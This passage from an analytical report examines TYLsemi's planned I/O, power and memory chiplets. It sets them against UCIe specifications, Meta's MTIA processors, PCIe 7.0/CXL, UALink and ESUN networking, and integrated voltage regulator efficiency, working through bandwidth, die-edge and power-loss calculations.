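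The adapter has more errors to correct at the highest speeds. UCIe allows one wrong bit in a million billion at 48 GT/s (billions of transfers per second on each wire), but one in a thousand billion at 64 GT/s. The basic unit of an advanced-package link has 64 data wires in each direction. At the permitted error rates, it could receive a wrong bit about every five minutes at 48 GT/s and about four every second at 64 GT/s. The adapter can correct these by having the data resent, but each resend adds delay.

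UCIe comes in two main versions because there are two ways to lay dies side by side. In a standard package, the wires between dies run through the package's ordinary base, which is cheap and allows fairly long connections. An advanced package adds a piece of silicon with much finer wiring, either a layer under all the dies (an interposer) or a small bridge under the edges of two neighbours. The contacts can then be closer together, but the dies have to be almost touching. Das Sharma (2025), in *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification*, gives these targets:

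| | Standard package (UCIe-S) | Advanced package (UCIe-A) |
|---|---|---|
| Data wires in each direction, per unit | 16 | 64 |
| Distance between contacts | 100–130 micrometres | 25–55 micrometres |
| Longest connection | 25 mm | 2 mm |
| Bandwidth per mm of edge at 32 GT/s | 224 GB/s | 1,317 GB/s |
| Bandwidth per mm of edge at 64 GT/s | 370 GB/s | 2,634 GB/s |
| Energy per bit at 32 GT/s | 0.75 picojoules | 0.3 picojoules |
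| Energy per bit at 64 GT/s | 0.75 picojoules | 0.5 picojoules |

The bandwidth figures count both directions together. Das Sharma measures bandwidth per millimetre of edge because designers run out of edge, or "shoreline". In The Next Platform's *UCI-Express Cranks Up Chiplet Interconnect Speeds* (2025), he says many designs are "shoreline-constrained", especially in AI. Memory stacks, I/O chiplets and any second compute die all need space along the same four sides, and making a die larger just to gain edge would be wasteful.

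Stacking the dies avoids this problem because the connections can cover the whole surface. UCIe's version for stacked dies runs at 4 GT/s or less and has a target of under 0.05 picojoules per bit. However, the contacts on the two dies have to line up, which makes it harder to combine chiplets that different companies designed separately.

The consortium released the current specification, UCIe 4.0, on 12 November 2026. TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration with UCIe 4.0* reprints the announcement. UCIe 4.0 arranges contacts more densely, which gives standard packages about 20% more bandwidth per millimetre at the two highest speeds. That would raise the table's 370 GB/s to about 440 GB/s.

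Version 4.0 also has an optional low-power mode, for which the announcement claims "up to 30-80% greater energy efficiency" at 64 GT/s. *UCIe 4.0 brings memory into chiplets* (Peddie, 2026) describes this as a 30% to 80% cut in the link's power, which is a much stronger claim. An 80% gain in efficiency reduces the energy per bit by 44%, whereas an 80% cut in power would make the link five times as efficient.

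The low-power mode also has conditions that may rule out many of the designs TYLsemi has in mind. According to Peddie, the two dies should use similar process generations, share supply voltages and be less than about 5 millimetres apart. A 2nm compute die and a 3nm I/O chiplet might qualify, but that becomes less likely as the compute die moves to newer processes and the I/O chiplet stays on 3nm.

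Another addition is a standard link between the compute die and a separate memory-controller chiplet. The consortium puts its bandwidth at about 2.5 terabytes per second per millimetre of edge, with 93.75% of the capacity available for data. This bandwidth is almost exactly 93.75% of the 2,634 GB/s in the table, so the new link seems to use the existing wires at their existing top speed. Its main benefit is that designers can change the type or amount of memory without redesigning the compute die.

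### What engineers have measured

The figures above are targets, and fewer measurements have been published. Global Unichip (GUC), which designs chips to order, announced in 2025 that its UCIe test chip ran at 32 GT/s. The chip used TSMC's 3nm-class process and advanced packaging. GUC's announcement, reprinted by TechPowerUp, gives a bandwidth of 5 terabits per second per millimetre in each direction. Both directions together provide 1,250 GB/s per millimetre, about 95% of the target. GUC was still testing the design across the full range of operating conditions.

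The evidence at 64 GT/s is weaker. GUC had already taped out a 40 GT/s version and planned to tape out a 64 GT/s one in the second half of 2025. Egis Technology (2025) announced that its subsidiary InPsytech would demonstrate UCIe 3.0 at 3nm that October, with speeds of up to 64 GT/s. Egis didn't publish measured error rates or energy use, which a customer would need before designing a die around that speed.

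TYLsemi's first chiplet doesn't need the highest speed. At 32 GT/s, the PCIe link in the earlier example would need 0.8 millimetres of edge instead of 0.4, and would use less power. At that speed, a compute die cut in half would need 15 millimetres of edge, which would leave much less room for memory. So with current silicon, the case for moving PCIe to a separate chiplet is stronger than the case for splitting the compute circuits.

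### Meta's MTIA chips

Meta has done both in its MTIA family of AI processors. *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) describes how the company divided each processor.

MTIA 300 has one compute chiplet, two network chiplets and several stacks of HBM. Meta designed it to train the models that recommend posts and videos. These models spread enormous tables over hundreds of accelerators, which spend much of their time exchanging data. Each network chiplet contains six 800-gigabit network interfaces, and the two chiplets together carry 1.2 terabytes per second (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026, *MTIA 300*). MTIA 300 sends this traffic straight from the package, whereas a conventional server would send it over a PCIe connection to separate network cards.

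MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets, so Meta had to use the more expensive kind of link. MTIA 500 has four smaller compute chiplets in a two-by-two square. The other three chiplets are two network chiplets and one that provides PCIe connections to the server's main processor and to outside network cards. The functions of these three chiplets are close to those TYLsemi wants to supply.

| Chip | Chiplets, apart from memory | Main use | Latest known status |
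|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | 1 compute, 2 network | Training recommendation models | In production by March 2026 |
| MTIA 400 | 2 compute, others unspecified | Generative AI and recommendations | Laboratory tests finished by March 2026 |
| MTIA 450 | Unspecified | Running generative AI models | In testing in September 2026, with deployment due in the first half of 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | 4 compute, 2 network, 1 for PCIe | Running generative AI models | Deployment due by the end of 2027 |

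Only MTIA 300 is definitely in production. Reuters' sources said in July that Meta would put an MTIA chip into production in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*), but Meta declined to comment and doesn't appear to have confirmed it since. The date for MTIA 450, the first half of 2027, comes from Sahara (2026), *Meta развернёт собственные ИИ-чипы MTIA 450 в дата-центрах в первой половине 2027*, and is slightly vaguer than the "early 2027" that Meta gave in March. The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) reported that Meta expected to finish work on MTIA 500 in October. It also calls MTIA 450 a training chip, but Meta says it designed the chip mainly to run trained models.

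Meta says it can now ship a new chip about every six months because its modular design lets it upgrade each chiplet separately. But it also says that hardware often reaches production two years after the design work, so it must have several generations in progress at once. A smaller company with one design team couldn't match this schedule just by buying chiplets.

It is also hard to tell how much of Meta's speed comes from reusing chiplets. Meta doesn't specify which ones it carried over unchanged, and the smaller compute chiplets in MTIA 500 must be new. MTIA 400, 450 and 500 also fit the same chassis, racks and network, which would save time even if the chips weren't made of chiplets. The performance figures don't isolate the effect of using chiplets either. From MTIA 300 to MTIA 500, memory bandwidth rises 4.5 times because Meta uses faster memory, and part of the 25-fold increase in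 computing speed comes from switching to a less precise number format.

Even with these reservations, MTIA supports Gupta's argument for dividing chips. A very large buyer that could have chosen any design put networking and PCIe on separate dies and added more dies in later generations.

It gives much less support for buying those dies from independent suppliers. Meta developed the whole family with Broadcom, so they could design both sides of every link together. Gupta told Tom's Hardware that UCIe is "moving into production deployments, including at hyperscalers", but MTIA isn't evidence of that. Meta helped found the UCIe Consortium, as Peddie notes, but it doesn't name the link between the dies in its description of the chips.

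Some of MTIA 300's advantage also comes from this joint design. The chip has 16 engines next to its compute grid that handle communication and send each request to the right network interface, and Meta wrote its communication software alongside the hardware. Krishnamurthy and Bland report that heavy communication slows large calculations by less than 0.5%, and that a shortcut for starting a transfer saves about 800 nanoseconds each time. A ready-made network chiplet would have to work with a customer's equivalent of those engines, or the customer would lose part of the benefit.

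### What UCIe leaves open

Two chiplets can both follow UCIe and still fail to work together. The electrical side is the most settled. According to Das Sharma's slides, each new version is backward compatible, so a 64 GT/s chiplet can connect to an older one at the older one's speed. But if the older one runs at 16 GT/s, the link has only a quarter of the bandwidth that the faster chiplet's designer may have counted on. Both chiplets also have to be designed for the same type of package, because the contact layouts for standard and advanced packages differ.

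Gupta told Tom's Hardware that UCIe "has done a very good job defining the electrical interface", but that the ecosystem "is still maturing at the protocol level". PCIe is the easiest case, because engineers have used it to connect different companies' products for years. Streaming mode leaves much more for the two companies to agree on. For example, if two dies share memory, they need the same rules for which address belongs to which die, what happens when both try to change the same data, and in what order requests take effect. If those rules differ, the system will fail even if UCIe delivers every bit correctly.

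For this reason, Gupta said, TYLsemi may sometimes have to provide the UCIe circuits on the customer's compute die as well as those on its own chiplet. This is a sensible way to get a first product working, and it spares the customer a difficult piece of design. But it makes one supplier responsible for both ends of the link. If another company's chiplet later turned out not to work with TYLsemi's circuits, the customer couldn't replace those circuits without taping out a new compute die.

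Gupta said TYLsemi could "potentially" add other companies' chiplets to the packages it builds, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company will focus on its own. TYLsemi's early customers are therefore unlikely to get the free choice of parts that "standards-based" suggests.

Recent versions of UCIe cover more of how the dies are managed after they are connected. Version 3.0 lets one chiplet load the start-up software for the others, so they don't each need their own storage. Version 4.0 adds ways to verify a chiplet's reports about its condition, protect management messages from tampering and reset chiplets in an orderly way. These features matter most when the parts come from companies that don't fully trust each other.

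As btw.media points out, the standard doesn't cover what a chiplet does, how to engineer the package, or who is responsible when something fails. A customer has to settle these in contracts.

### Tests between different companies' chiplets

Intel and Synopsys demonstrated the first UCIe test chip with circuits from two companies in 2023, according to Synopsys. Progress after that was slow. Slides from the 2025 Future of Memory and Storage conference listed as obstacles the lack of laboratories where companies could test their chiplets together and the high risk of sending a design to be manufactured without such tests. The presenters proposed testing two suppliers' UCIe designs against each other in simulation, which can reveal mistakes before companies pay to make the chips but can't reproduce every electrical problem in a real package.

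At the Chiplet Summit in early 2026, Intel and Cadence connected chiplets that they had designed independently. The UCIe Consortium's *Chiplet Summit 2026* (2026) calls it the industry's first live demonstration of its kind for UCIe-S. This is useful evidence that the electrical interface works between different companies' chiplets, but they ran at 16 GT/s, a quarter of the current maximum, and in a standard package, which is the less demanding kind. A test chip also doesn't show that two finished products can share memory, start up together or run reliably for years.

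A commercial product with open UCIe connections is about a year away. AMD plans to add UCIe 1.1 to its Versal RF chips, which process radio signals, so that customers can attach chiplets from other suppliers. AMD expects production chiplets in the fourth quarter of 2027 and will extend UCIe to more of its products "as the market matures". TYLsemi expects samples of its first I/O chiplet in the second half of 2027, so the market could still be very new when it starts selling.

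Other groups are trying to set rules for the layers above the electrical connection. Arm's Chiplet System Architecture defines common ways to divide an Arm-based system into chiplets and for those chiplets to communicate. Arm has also given the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, a version that doesn't depend on Arm's processor designs. Tenstorrent, an AI chip company that uses RISC-V, started the Open Chiplet Atlas, which aims to set open rules at every level from the physical connection to the software.

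These efforts would help TYLsemi if the industry settled on one set of rules, or on compatible sets. If Arm and RISC-V designers follow different rules, TYLsemi may have to support both, since Gupta says it is talking to developers of both kinds of server processor.

Egis could provide an early test of whether independently designed parts work together in a product that customers can buy. Its subsidiary InPsytech supplies the UCIe circuits in the group's Arm-based processor, Mobius100. It would do so if Egis connected that processor to a TYLsemi chiplet and TYLsemi hadn't licensed the chiplet's UCIe circuits from InPsytech.

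## Choosing the connectivity, power and memory chiplets

Engineers at Egis or any other company need to know a TYLsemi chiplet's size, speed, power use and package type before they can attach it to a processor. TYLsemi has made only some of these details public. Most of those come from Gupta's interview with Tom's Hardware, because the product descriptions in the July press release contain no technical figures.

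| Part | Job | Published specification |
|---|---|---|
| TYL.IO PCIe | Connects the processor to the rest of the server | 32 lanes of PCIe 7.0/CXL, 3nm, UCIe link to the compute die |
| TYL.IO Scale | Connects accelerators within a rack | About 72 lanes, "224G+" SerDes, ESUN and UALink |
| TYL.IO EIC | Provides the electrical half of an optical link | None |
| TYL.Power | Lowers the voltage inside the package | 16nm, built-in passive components, feedback control |
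| TYL.Mem | Connects memory | None |

### Connecting the processor to the server

An accelerator depends on the server's central processor to load its programs, give it work and send it data from drives and network cards. Most servers connect the two with PCIe. A PCIe connection consists of lanes, each with one pair of wires for sending and another for receiving, and designers add lanes to get more bandwidth.

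PCI-SIG, the consortium that owns PCIe, set the speed of version 7.0 at 128 GT/s per lane. Transmitters reach this speed with PAM4, which uses four voltage levels instead of two so that each pulse carries two bits. Noise can more easily turn one level into another because the levels are closer together, so PCIe also sends extra data for correcting errors.

Thirty-two lanes at 128 gigabits per second carry 4,096 gigabits, or 512 gigabytes (GB), per second in each direction. PCI-SIG gives the same 512 GB/s for 16 lanes because it adds the two directions together. Counted that way, TYLsemi's chiplet would carry 1,024 GB/s. The usable rate is at most 472 GB/s each way, because PCIe 7.0 reserves 20 bytes of every 256-byte block for error correction and link management. Packet headers take up part of that 472 GB/s.

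The UCIe link has to carry this traffic between the chiplet and the compute die. The consortium's published targets give these requirements for the full 512 GB/s each way:

| UCIe link | Units needed | Edge on each die | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced package, 32 GT/s | 2 | 0.8 mm | 2.5 W |
| Advanced package, 64 GT/s | 1 | 0.4 mm | 4.1 W |
| Standard package, 32 GT/s | 8 | 4.6 mm | 6.1 W |
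| Standard package, 64 GT/s | 4 | 2.8 mm | 6.1 W |

The units match the PCIe rate exactly. UCIe needs some capacity for its own checks, but some of PCIe's overhead doesn't have to cross the link, so the fit would be tight but possible. At the density TechPowerUp reported for GUC's 32 GT/s test chip, the link would need 0.82 millimetres of chiplet edge.

A standard package would also work. The link would take up more of the die's edge, but a company making a server processor without HBM might accept that to avoid the cost of advanced packaging. TYLsemi hasn't specified the package type, the UCIe version or the link speed. This is the most serious gap in the specification, because the customer has to design the matching half of the link into its own die.

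The first chiplet seems to suit server processors better than AI accelerators. Gupta told Tom's Hardware that it takes over the PCIe functions "that would normally sit on a large server processor". AMD's recent EPYC server processors have 128 lanes, so a similar processor would need four of these chiplets. An accelerator often has only 16 lanes to its host, so half of one chiplet's lanes would be idle unless it used them for network cards or drives.

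Egis's Mobius100 could be a good match because it is a server processor. But Egis's chairman, Steve Lo, described it in TYLsemi's press release as a 3nm-class design, so moving PCIe to a 3nm chiplet wouldn't put those circuits on a cheaper process. Egis would save design work and might get a better yield from a smaller main die, but the larger saving would come only if a later Mobius moved to 2nm and kept the same I/O chiplet.

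CXL uses the same wires as PCIe but lets the processor and an attached device work on shared memory. With ordinary PCIe, software usually copies a block of data from one memory to the other. CXL lets either side read individual pieces of data, and the hardware tracks changes so that neither uses an out-of-date copy. A server can also use CXL to add memory beyond what fits in the processor's memory slots.

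CXL 4.0, released in November 2025, doubled the speed from 64 to 128 GT/s (CXL Consortium, 2025). Alibaba noted in the CXL Consortium's *Statement of Support for CXL 4.0 Specification* (2025) that the new version supports PCIe 7.0. CXL 4.0 also lets a host and an accelerator combine several ports into one faster connection, so a 32-lane chiplet might offer two 16-lane ports that work as one. This is an inference, because TYLsemi hasn't said which CXL version it will support or how customers can divide the lanes into ports.

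At 128 GT/s, a signal weakens quickly in a circuit board. CXL 4.0 allows up to four retimers, chips that receive the signal and send out a clean copy, along one connection. Each retimer adds cost, power use and a little delay, so a customer also needs to know how far TYLsemi's SerDes can send a signal without one.

Devices that can use the full speed should start to appear at about the same time as the chiplet. *128 ГБ/с для накопителей* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Silicon Motion expects the first samples of its PCIe 7.0 drive controllers in the second half of 2027. TYLsemi expects its first I/O samples in the same period. Older devices will work with the chiplet at their own speeds because PCIe is backward compatible.

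But PCI-SIG plans to release PCIe 8.0, at 256 GT/s, by 2028, and TYLsemi expects its customers' processors to reach the market in 2029 or 2030. In principle this favours a separate chiplet, which the customer could replace while keeping the compute die. The compute die would then need a UCIe link with twice the capacity that PCIe 7.0 requires. With advanced packaging, that takes less than a millimetre of extra die edge, so it would be worth including.

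Alphawave, where both TYLsemi founders worked, had already taped out a ready-made I/O chiplet in 2024, according to Power Systems Design's *Industry-First, Multi-Protocol I/O Connectivity Chiplet* (2024). It used TSMC's 7nm process, supported Ethernet, PCIe and CXL, and carried 1.6 terabits per second. TYLsemi's would carry about two and a half times as much in each direction. The earlier chiplet suggests that the founders know the problem well, but Qualcomm now owns that work and could compete with them.

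A customer could also license PCIe circuits and place them in a stack of dies. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys validates a PCIe 6.0 PHY inside a face-to-face 3D stack* describes a test of this at 64 GT/s, half the speed of PCIe 7.0. The customer would have more design work but could choose the shape and position of the circuits. A TYLsemi chiplet comes as a fixed die, and the company hasn't published its area, power use or delay. The 100 square millimetres in TYLsemi's cost example is only an illustration.

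### Connecting accelerators within a rack

PCIe is too slow for the traffic between accelerators that run one large model together. In a common arrangement, each accelerator holds part of every layer of the model. It calculates its part of the result, then exchanges it with the others before any of them can start on the next layer. This happens many times for every word a chatbot produces, so a slow connection can leave the accelerators waiting much of the time.

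A **scale-up network** lets the accelerators in a rack, or a few neighbouring racks, use each other's memory. A **scale-out network** connects more servers across the data centre, with less bandwidth for each accelerator and longer delays. Nvidia's NVLink is the best-known scale-up network. Companies that don't want to depend on Nvidia have been developing open alternatives, and TYLsemi plans to support two of them.

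Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink) is a complete standard for communication between accelerators. It lets one accelerator read from another's memory, write to it or carry out a simple operation there, such as adding to a stored number. UALink uses Ethernet's electrical signalling but has its own data format, which keeps delays short and predictable. It supports up to 1,024 accelerators and needs switches built for it.

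Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN) keeps Ethernet's data format so companies can adapt the switches they already make. Its members are working on how switches should forward traffic and avoid losing any of it when a link is busy. ESUN leaves most of what happens inside the accelerator to other specifications, so two accelerators could use the same ESUN switch and still need another specification for reading each other's memory.

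| | UALink | ESUN |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | UALink Consortium | Open Compute Project |
| First milestone | 200-gigabit specification, April 2025 | Working group launched, October 2025 |
| Data format | Its own | Ethernet |
| Switches | Built for UALink | Adapted from Ethernet |
| Memory operations | Part of the standard | Left to other specifications |

UALink's first specification was complete six months before the ESUN group began work, but ESUN can draw on a much larger supply of switches, cables and test equipment. ESUN also started with support from Broadcom and Nvidia. AMD, Meta and Microsoft have backed both efforts, so it is hard to tell from their membership which one they will use. Supporting both is a reasonable hedge for TYLsemi.

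Supporting both ESUN and UALink may not cost much because they use similar electrical signals. One SerDes design could serve both, with different digital logic behind it. TYLsemi hasn't said whether it will make one chiplet that switches between them or two versions, or which revision of either standard it will follow. Its press release lists ESUN and UALink among the connections it supports "today", but Gupta described this chiplet as the next product after PCIe and gave no sample date.

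Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying it will have "around 72 lanes and approximately 14 TB/s of bandwidth". The unit is almost certainly wrong. At 200 gigabits per second each, 72 lanes carry 14.4 terabits per second, or 1.8 terabytes per second, in each direction. To carry 14 terabytes per second, each lane would need to run at almost 1,600 gigabits per second, or about 780 if the figure counted both directions. Both rates are far above that of the chiplet's "224G+" SerDes.

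The 200- and 224-gigabit figures are compatible. Synopsys' *Scaling Bandwidth for AI/HPC Multi-Die Designs with Ethernet, PCIe & UCIe IP* gives the electrical lane's speed as 224 gigabits per second. Ethernet lanes in this class deliver 200 gigabits per second of data, and error correction and other overhead take up the rest.

Even at the corrected figure, TYLsemi's chiplet would be fast. It would match the NVLink bandwidth of an Nvidia Rubin GPU, which is 3.6 terabytes per second counting both directions. It would also have 1.5 times the combined bandwidth of the two network chiplets in Meta's MTIA 300. If each port uses four lanes, as is usual for 800 gigabits per second, the chiplet would have 18 ports.

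The link to the compute die is correspondingly larger. With advanced packaging at 32 GT/s, it would take up 2.7 millimetres of die edge and use about 9 watts. With a standard package, it would need 16 millimetres at that speed and nearly 10 at 64 GT/s, which is too much for most AI processors. So a customer that wants this chiplet will probably have to pay for advanced packaging, which it will usually need for HBM anyway.

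The SerDes will use much more power than the UCIe link. At an assumed 5 picojoules per bit, 14.4 terabits per second takes 72 watts, not counting the chiplet's digital logic. The customer has to supply that power to the package and remove the heat. TYLsemi hasn't published a power figure, and Gupta said only that the device would be "considerably larger" than the PCIe chiplet.

### The planned chip for optical links

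At 200 gigabits per lane, a copper cable works over only a metre or two, which is enough within a rack but not for connecting several racks. Data centres use optical fibre for longer distances. In the usual design, an electrical signal travels from the processor or switch across the circuit board to the front of the machine, where a module converts it to light. The SerDes uses a lot of power to send the signal across the board.

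Co-packaged optics moves that conversion into the processor's package, so the electrical signal travels only a few millimetres. This generally takes two chips. The photonic chip guides the light, switches it on and off or varies its strength to represent data, and detects incoming light. The **electronic integrated circuit (EIC)** drives the photonic chip and amplifies the very weak currents from its detectors.

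TYLsemi plans to make the EIC. A customer would still need a photonic chip, lasers, a way to attach the fibres and a packager that can align them. The EIC has to suit the photonic chip, because photonic chips vary in the voltages they need and the signals they produce. So TYLsemi will find it harder to sell the same EIC to many customers than the same PCIe chiplet, unless it picks one photonic supplier and persuades its customers to use that supplier.

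TYLsemi has published no data rate, photonic partner or date for the EIC. It will also compete with its founders' former employer, Alphawave Semi. I-Connect007's *Alphawave Semi Delivers Foundational AI Platform IP for Scale-Up and Scale-Out Networks* describes a product range that already included 224-gigabit links over co-packaged optics, UALink controllers and 64 GT/s UCIe. Marvell plans to buy Lumentum, which would give it lasers as well as chip design. A customer that needs optical links soon would do better to plan its package around one of these suppliers.

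### Bringing in the power

A modern compute die runs at a low voltage, which reduces the energy each transistor uses. But power is voltage multiplied by current, so a high-power die running at low voltage needs a very large current. A die that uses 1,000 watts at 0.75 volts needs about 1,333 amps, several times what a car's starter motor draws.

The wiring between the voltage converter on the circuit board and the die has some resistance, which wastes power. The loss equals the current squared times the resistance, so doubling the current quadruples it. If the resistance is 0.1 milliohms, a value chosen for illustration, a current of 1,333 amps wastes 178 watts. The voltage also falls by 0.13 volts, so the board has to supply 0.88 volts for the die to receive 0.75.

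An integrated voltage regulator (IVR) avoids part of this loss by letting power enter the package at a higher voltage. If it enters at 1.8 volts and the regulator is 90% efficient, the package draws 1,111 watts to deliver 1,000. The current is only 617 amps, which wastes 38 watts in the same wiring. The regulator wastes another 111 watts, for a total of 149. More generally, the loss is

*L* = *P*(1/*η* − 1) + (*P*/(*ηV*))² *R*

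*P* is the power the die needs, *η* is the regulator's efficiency, *V* is the voltage entering the package and *R* is the resistance of the wiring. The first term is the heat from the regulator and the second is that from the wiring. The table uses 0.1 milliohms for *R* throughout and rounds to the nearest watt.

| Power delivery | Current into the package | Lost in wiring | Lost in regulator | Total loss |
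|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 W, no IVR | 1,333 A | 178 W | None | 178 W |
| 1,000 W, IVR at 90% | 617 A | 38 W | 111 W | 149 W |
| 2,000 W, no IVR | 2,667 A | 711 W | None | 711 W |
| 2,000 W, IVR at 90% | 1,235 A | 152 W | 222 W | 375 W |

For a 1,000-watt processor with good wiring, the IVR saves 29 watts, about 2% of the total, and the saving disappears if the IVR's efficiency drops below about 88%. At 2,000 watts it saves 336 watts and remains worthwhile down to an efficiency of just under 80%. The case for an IVR is therefore marginal at 1,000 watts but strong at 2,000.

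The example leaves out losses in the board's converter, which steps a higher supply voltage down to either 0.75 or 1.8 volts. Those losses may be smaller at 1.8 volts because the converter handles less current, which would favour the IVR. The example also assumes that the regulator sits right next to the circuits it supplies. If TYL.Power instead sits beside the compute die, the full 1,333 amps still has to flow sideways through the package, which reduces the saving.

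#### How efficient real regulators are

Most IVRs are **buck converters**. Transistors switch an inductor, a small coil, between the incoming supply and ground millions of times a second. The output voltage depends on how much of each cycle the inductor spends connected to the supply. Converting 1.8 volts to 0.75 requires about 42% of each cycle. The inductor and a set of capacitors smooth the result into a steady voltage.

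The inductors have to fit in the package. Faster switching allows smaller inductors, but every switch wastes a little energy. Designers therefore put much of their effort into the inductors. The inductors and capacitors are the "embedded passives" in TYL.Power's specification. The transistors gain little from a very new process, so 16nm is a sensible choice.

Ferric, which makes IVRs, has published figures for the same conversion as in the example. According to How2Power, Ferric's regulator peaks at 90% efficiency when converting 1.8 volts to 0.75 volts at 96 amps, and reaches 89% at 160 amps. These figures are only just above the 88% break-even point. At 89%, the total loss in the 1,000-watt example is 163 watts, so the saving shrinks to 15 watts.

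Electronic Design's *The Rise of the Integrated Voltage Regulator* gives the area of Ferric's device as 35.5 square millimetres. Supplying 1,333 amps would take nine of them at up to 160 amps each, covering 320 square millimetres. Running each at 96 amps would raise the efficiency to 90%, but would take 14 devices, covering nearly 500 square millimetres. That much space is hard to find beside the compute die, so Ferric designed the device to go underneath the processor, where the current has only a short vertical path.

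According to the same article, 64 linked devices can supply more than 10 kilowatts. At 160 amps each, they would supply 10,240 amps, which is only 7.7 kilowatts at 0.75 volts, so supplying more than 10 kilowatts must require a higher output voltage.

Intel's research on regulators for stacked chiplets is less useful for judging TYL.Power. eeNews Europe's *Fully integrated voltage regulator for 3D chiplet packages* reports up to 37.6% higher efficiency, but compares the design with a linear regulator, which lowers voltage by turning the excess into heat. Intel tested its design at up to 1 amp, less than a thousandth of what a large AI processor needs.

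#### Faster response and lower voltage

An IVR can also save power by reacting faster. When many circuits on the die start work at once, the current jumps and the voltage dips until the regulator responds. If the voltage dips too far, signals arrive late and the processor makes errors. Designers therefore set the normal voltage higher to leave room for these dips, which wastes power the rest of the time. Mukund Krishna of Empower Semiconductor, another IVR company, told Electronic Design that smaller dips let you "effectively run the load at a lower voltage".

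Reducing the voltage safety margin could save more power than is saved in the wiring. Most of a processor's power use rises with the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage by 5% saves roughly 10%, or about 100 watts in the 1,000-watt example. According to Tom's Hardware, TYL.Power will use measurements from the compute die to adjust its output, which could help reduce the margin. But TYLsemi hasn't said how fast TYL.Power responds, and the customer would have to put suitable sensors on its own die.

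PowerLattice, a start-up that has raised $31 million, expects its in-package power chiplet to cut the power a processor needs by more than half, according to The Component Club's *PowerLattice Develops Power Delivery Chiplet That Cuts Power by 50%* (2026). In the 1,000-watt example, eliminating all wiring loss would save only 15%. Halving the processor's own power use by lowering its voltage alone would require a reduction of about 29%, far more than a normal safety margin. PowerLattice may be comparing its chiplet with a much less efficient system, but a buyer would need the details before relying on that figure.

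PowerLattice also describes its chiplet as the first of its kind for AI accelerators. Empower has been promoting a similar product, which Silicon Semiconductor's *Eliminating external regulators in chiplet architectures* describes as a power chiplet inside the package. Empower argues that its product frees board space, reduces the number of power contacts on the package and makes it easier to give different chiplets different voltages. This flexibility matters for TYLsemi because a package with a 2nm compute die, 3nm I/O and memory will need several voltages.

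#### The heat problem

Although an IVR reduces the total loss, it can make the package hotter. In the 1,000-watt example, the 178 watts lost without an IVR are spread along the board, the contacts and the package. An IVR would give off 111 watts beside or beneath a die that is already difficult to cool. A cooling system designed for 1,000 watts might then have to remove more than 1,100.

Intel faced this trade-off when it built voltage regulators into some of its processors. It moved away from them with its sixth generation, and TechInsights cites the extra heat so close to the processor as one apparent reason. Intel was still working on built-in regulators in 2022. Liquid cooling, now common for AI systems, makes the problem easier to handle, but the heat still has to get out of the regulator and past the components around it.

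A customer can't judge TYL.Power on any of this yet, because TYLsemi hasn't published the chiplet's input voltage, maximum current, efficiency, area or position in the package. Efficiency at full load is the most important, because a peak figure measured at light load would make the chiplet look worthwhile for a processor that would be better without it.

### Connecting the memory

Tom's Hardware had no specification for TYL.Mem, but assumes it will contain memory controllers, which decide when to read and write, and the circuits that send and receive the signals. That would fit TYLsemi's description of a "memory connectivity" family. If so, customers would still have to buy the memory itself, which is the harder part to obtain during a shortage.

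The best reason to put these circuits on a separate chiplet is the space that HBM takes up along the compute die's edges. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires, each carrying 8 gigabits per second at the standard speed, for a total of about 2 terabytes per second. That many wires are practical only if they are very short, so the stack has to sit right beside the die. Each stack is about a centimetre wide, so a die at the reticle limit can fit three along each of its 33-millimetre sides, leaving the two shorter sides for I/O and any second compute die.

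The memory link in UCIe 4.0 would need much less edge. At its target of about 2.5 terabytes per second per millimetre, half in each direction, reading 2 terabytes per second would take roughly 1.7 millimetres. Peddie calculates that 10 millimetres could theoretically support 25 terabytes per second, but says the package layout, controller and memory determine how much of that a processor can use.

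The layout may be the biggest obstacle. A memory chiplet needs only 1.7 millimetres of the compute die's edge for each stack, but it needs about a centimetre of its own edge to connect to that stack. Since an advanced UCIe link can be no more than 2 millimetres long, six wide chiplets can't fit along a short stretch of the compute die. The designer would save a lot of edge only if each chiplet served several stacks, for example one on each of its three free sides. This is an inference from the dimensions, as TYLsemi hasn't described a layout.

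The extra step also uses power and adds delay. At UCIe's target of 0.5 picojoules per bit, moving 2 terabytes per second from the memory chiplet to the compute die takes about 8 watts, on top of what HBM's own connection uses. Eight stacks would add 66 watts. Connecting HBM directly is probably better for a processor that has enough room along its edge for its memory.

Customers who want to put the memory interface on the compute die can license the circuits. GUC is developing an interface for HBM4E, the next version of HBM, on a 2nm process, according to Design & Reuse's *GUC Announces 2nm 16 Gbps HBM4E IP*. A company could include it in a 2nm compute die instead of using a separate chiplet. Doing so would use expensive silicon for circuits that shrink poorly, but avoid the extra link between chiplets.

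A memory chiplet would be more attractive to a company that wants to sell the same compute die in several versions. One version might use HBM for speed, and another might use LPDDR for lower cost and greater capacity. Peddie notes that such a chiplet could manage LPDDR as well as HBM. This might be especially useful to small companies that can afford only one compute die.

Memory makers may be better placed than TYLsemi to supply the memory chiplet. Peddie expects they could develop reusable controllers and sell them to several processor companies. HBM4 stacks already have a logic die at the bottom, and SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung makes its version on its own SF4 process. If a memory maker put a UCIe connection on that die, the customer wouldn't need a separate chiplet for HBM. Samsung has an interest in UCIe, since one of its executives is president of the UCIe consortium.

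SPHBM4, another new standard, could reduce the need for advanced packaging. It has a 512-bit interface and doesn't need a silicon interposer. Shilov (2026), in *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*, describes it as offering HBM4-class bandwidth. SPHBM4 has a quarter as many wires as HBM4, so each has to run four times as fast to match HBM4's bandwidth. TYL.Mem could provide the circuits for this. An SPHBM4 option would suit the smaller customers TYLsemi wants to attract, but the company hasn't mentioned the standard.

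In the meantime, TYLsemi's PCIe chiplet could provide extra memory through CXL for data that an accelerator needs less often. Its 512 GB/s each way is about a quarter of what one HBM4 stack can deliver, so it couldn't replace HBM for data the accelerator uses constantly. A customer starting a design now has to choose another supplier's interface for the accelerator's main memory.

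## Working out what the chip will cost

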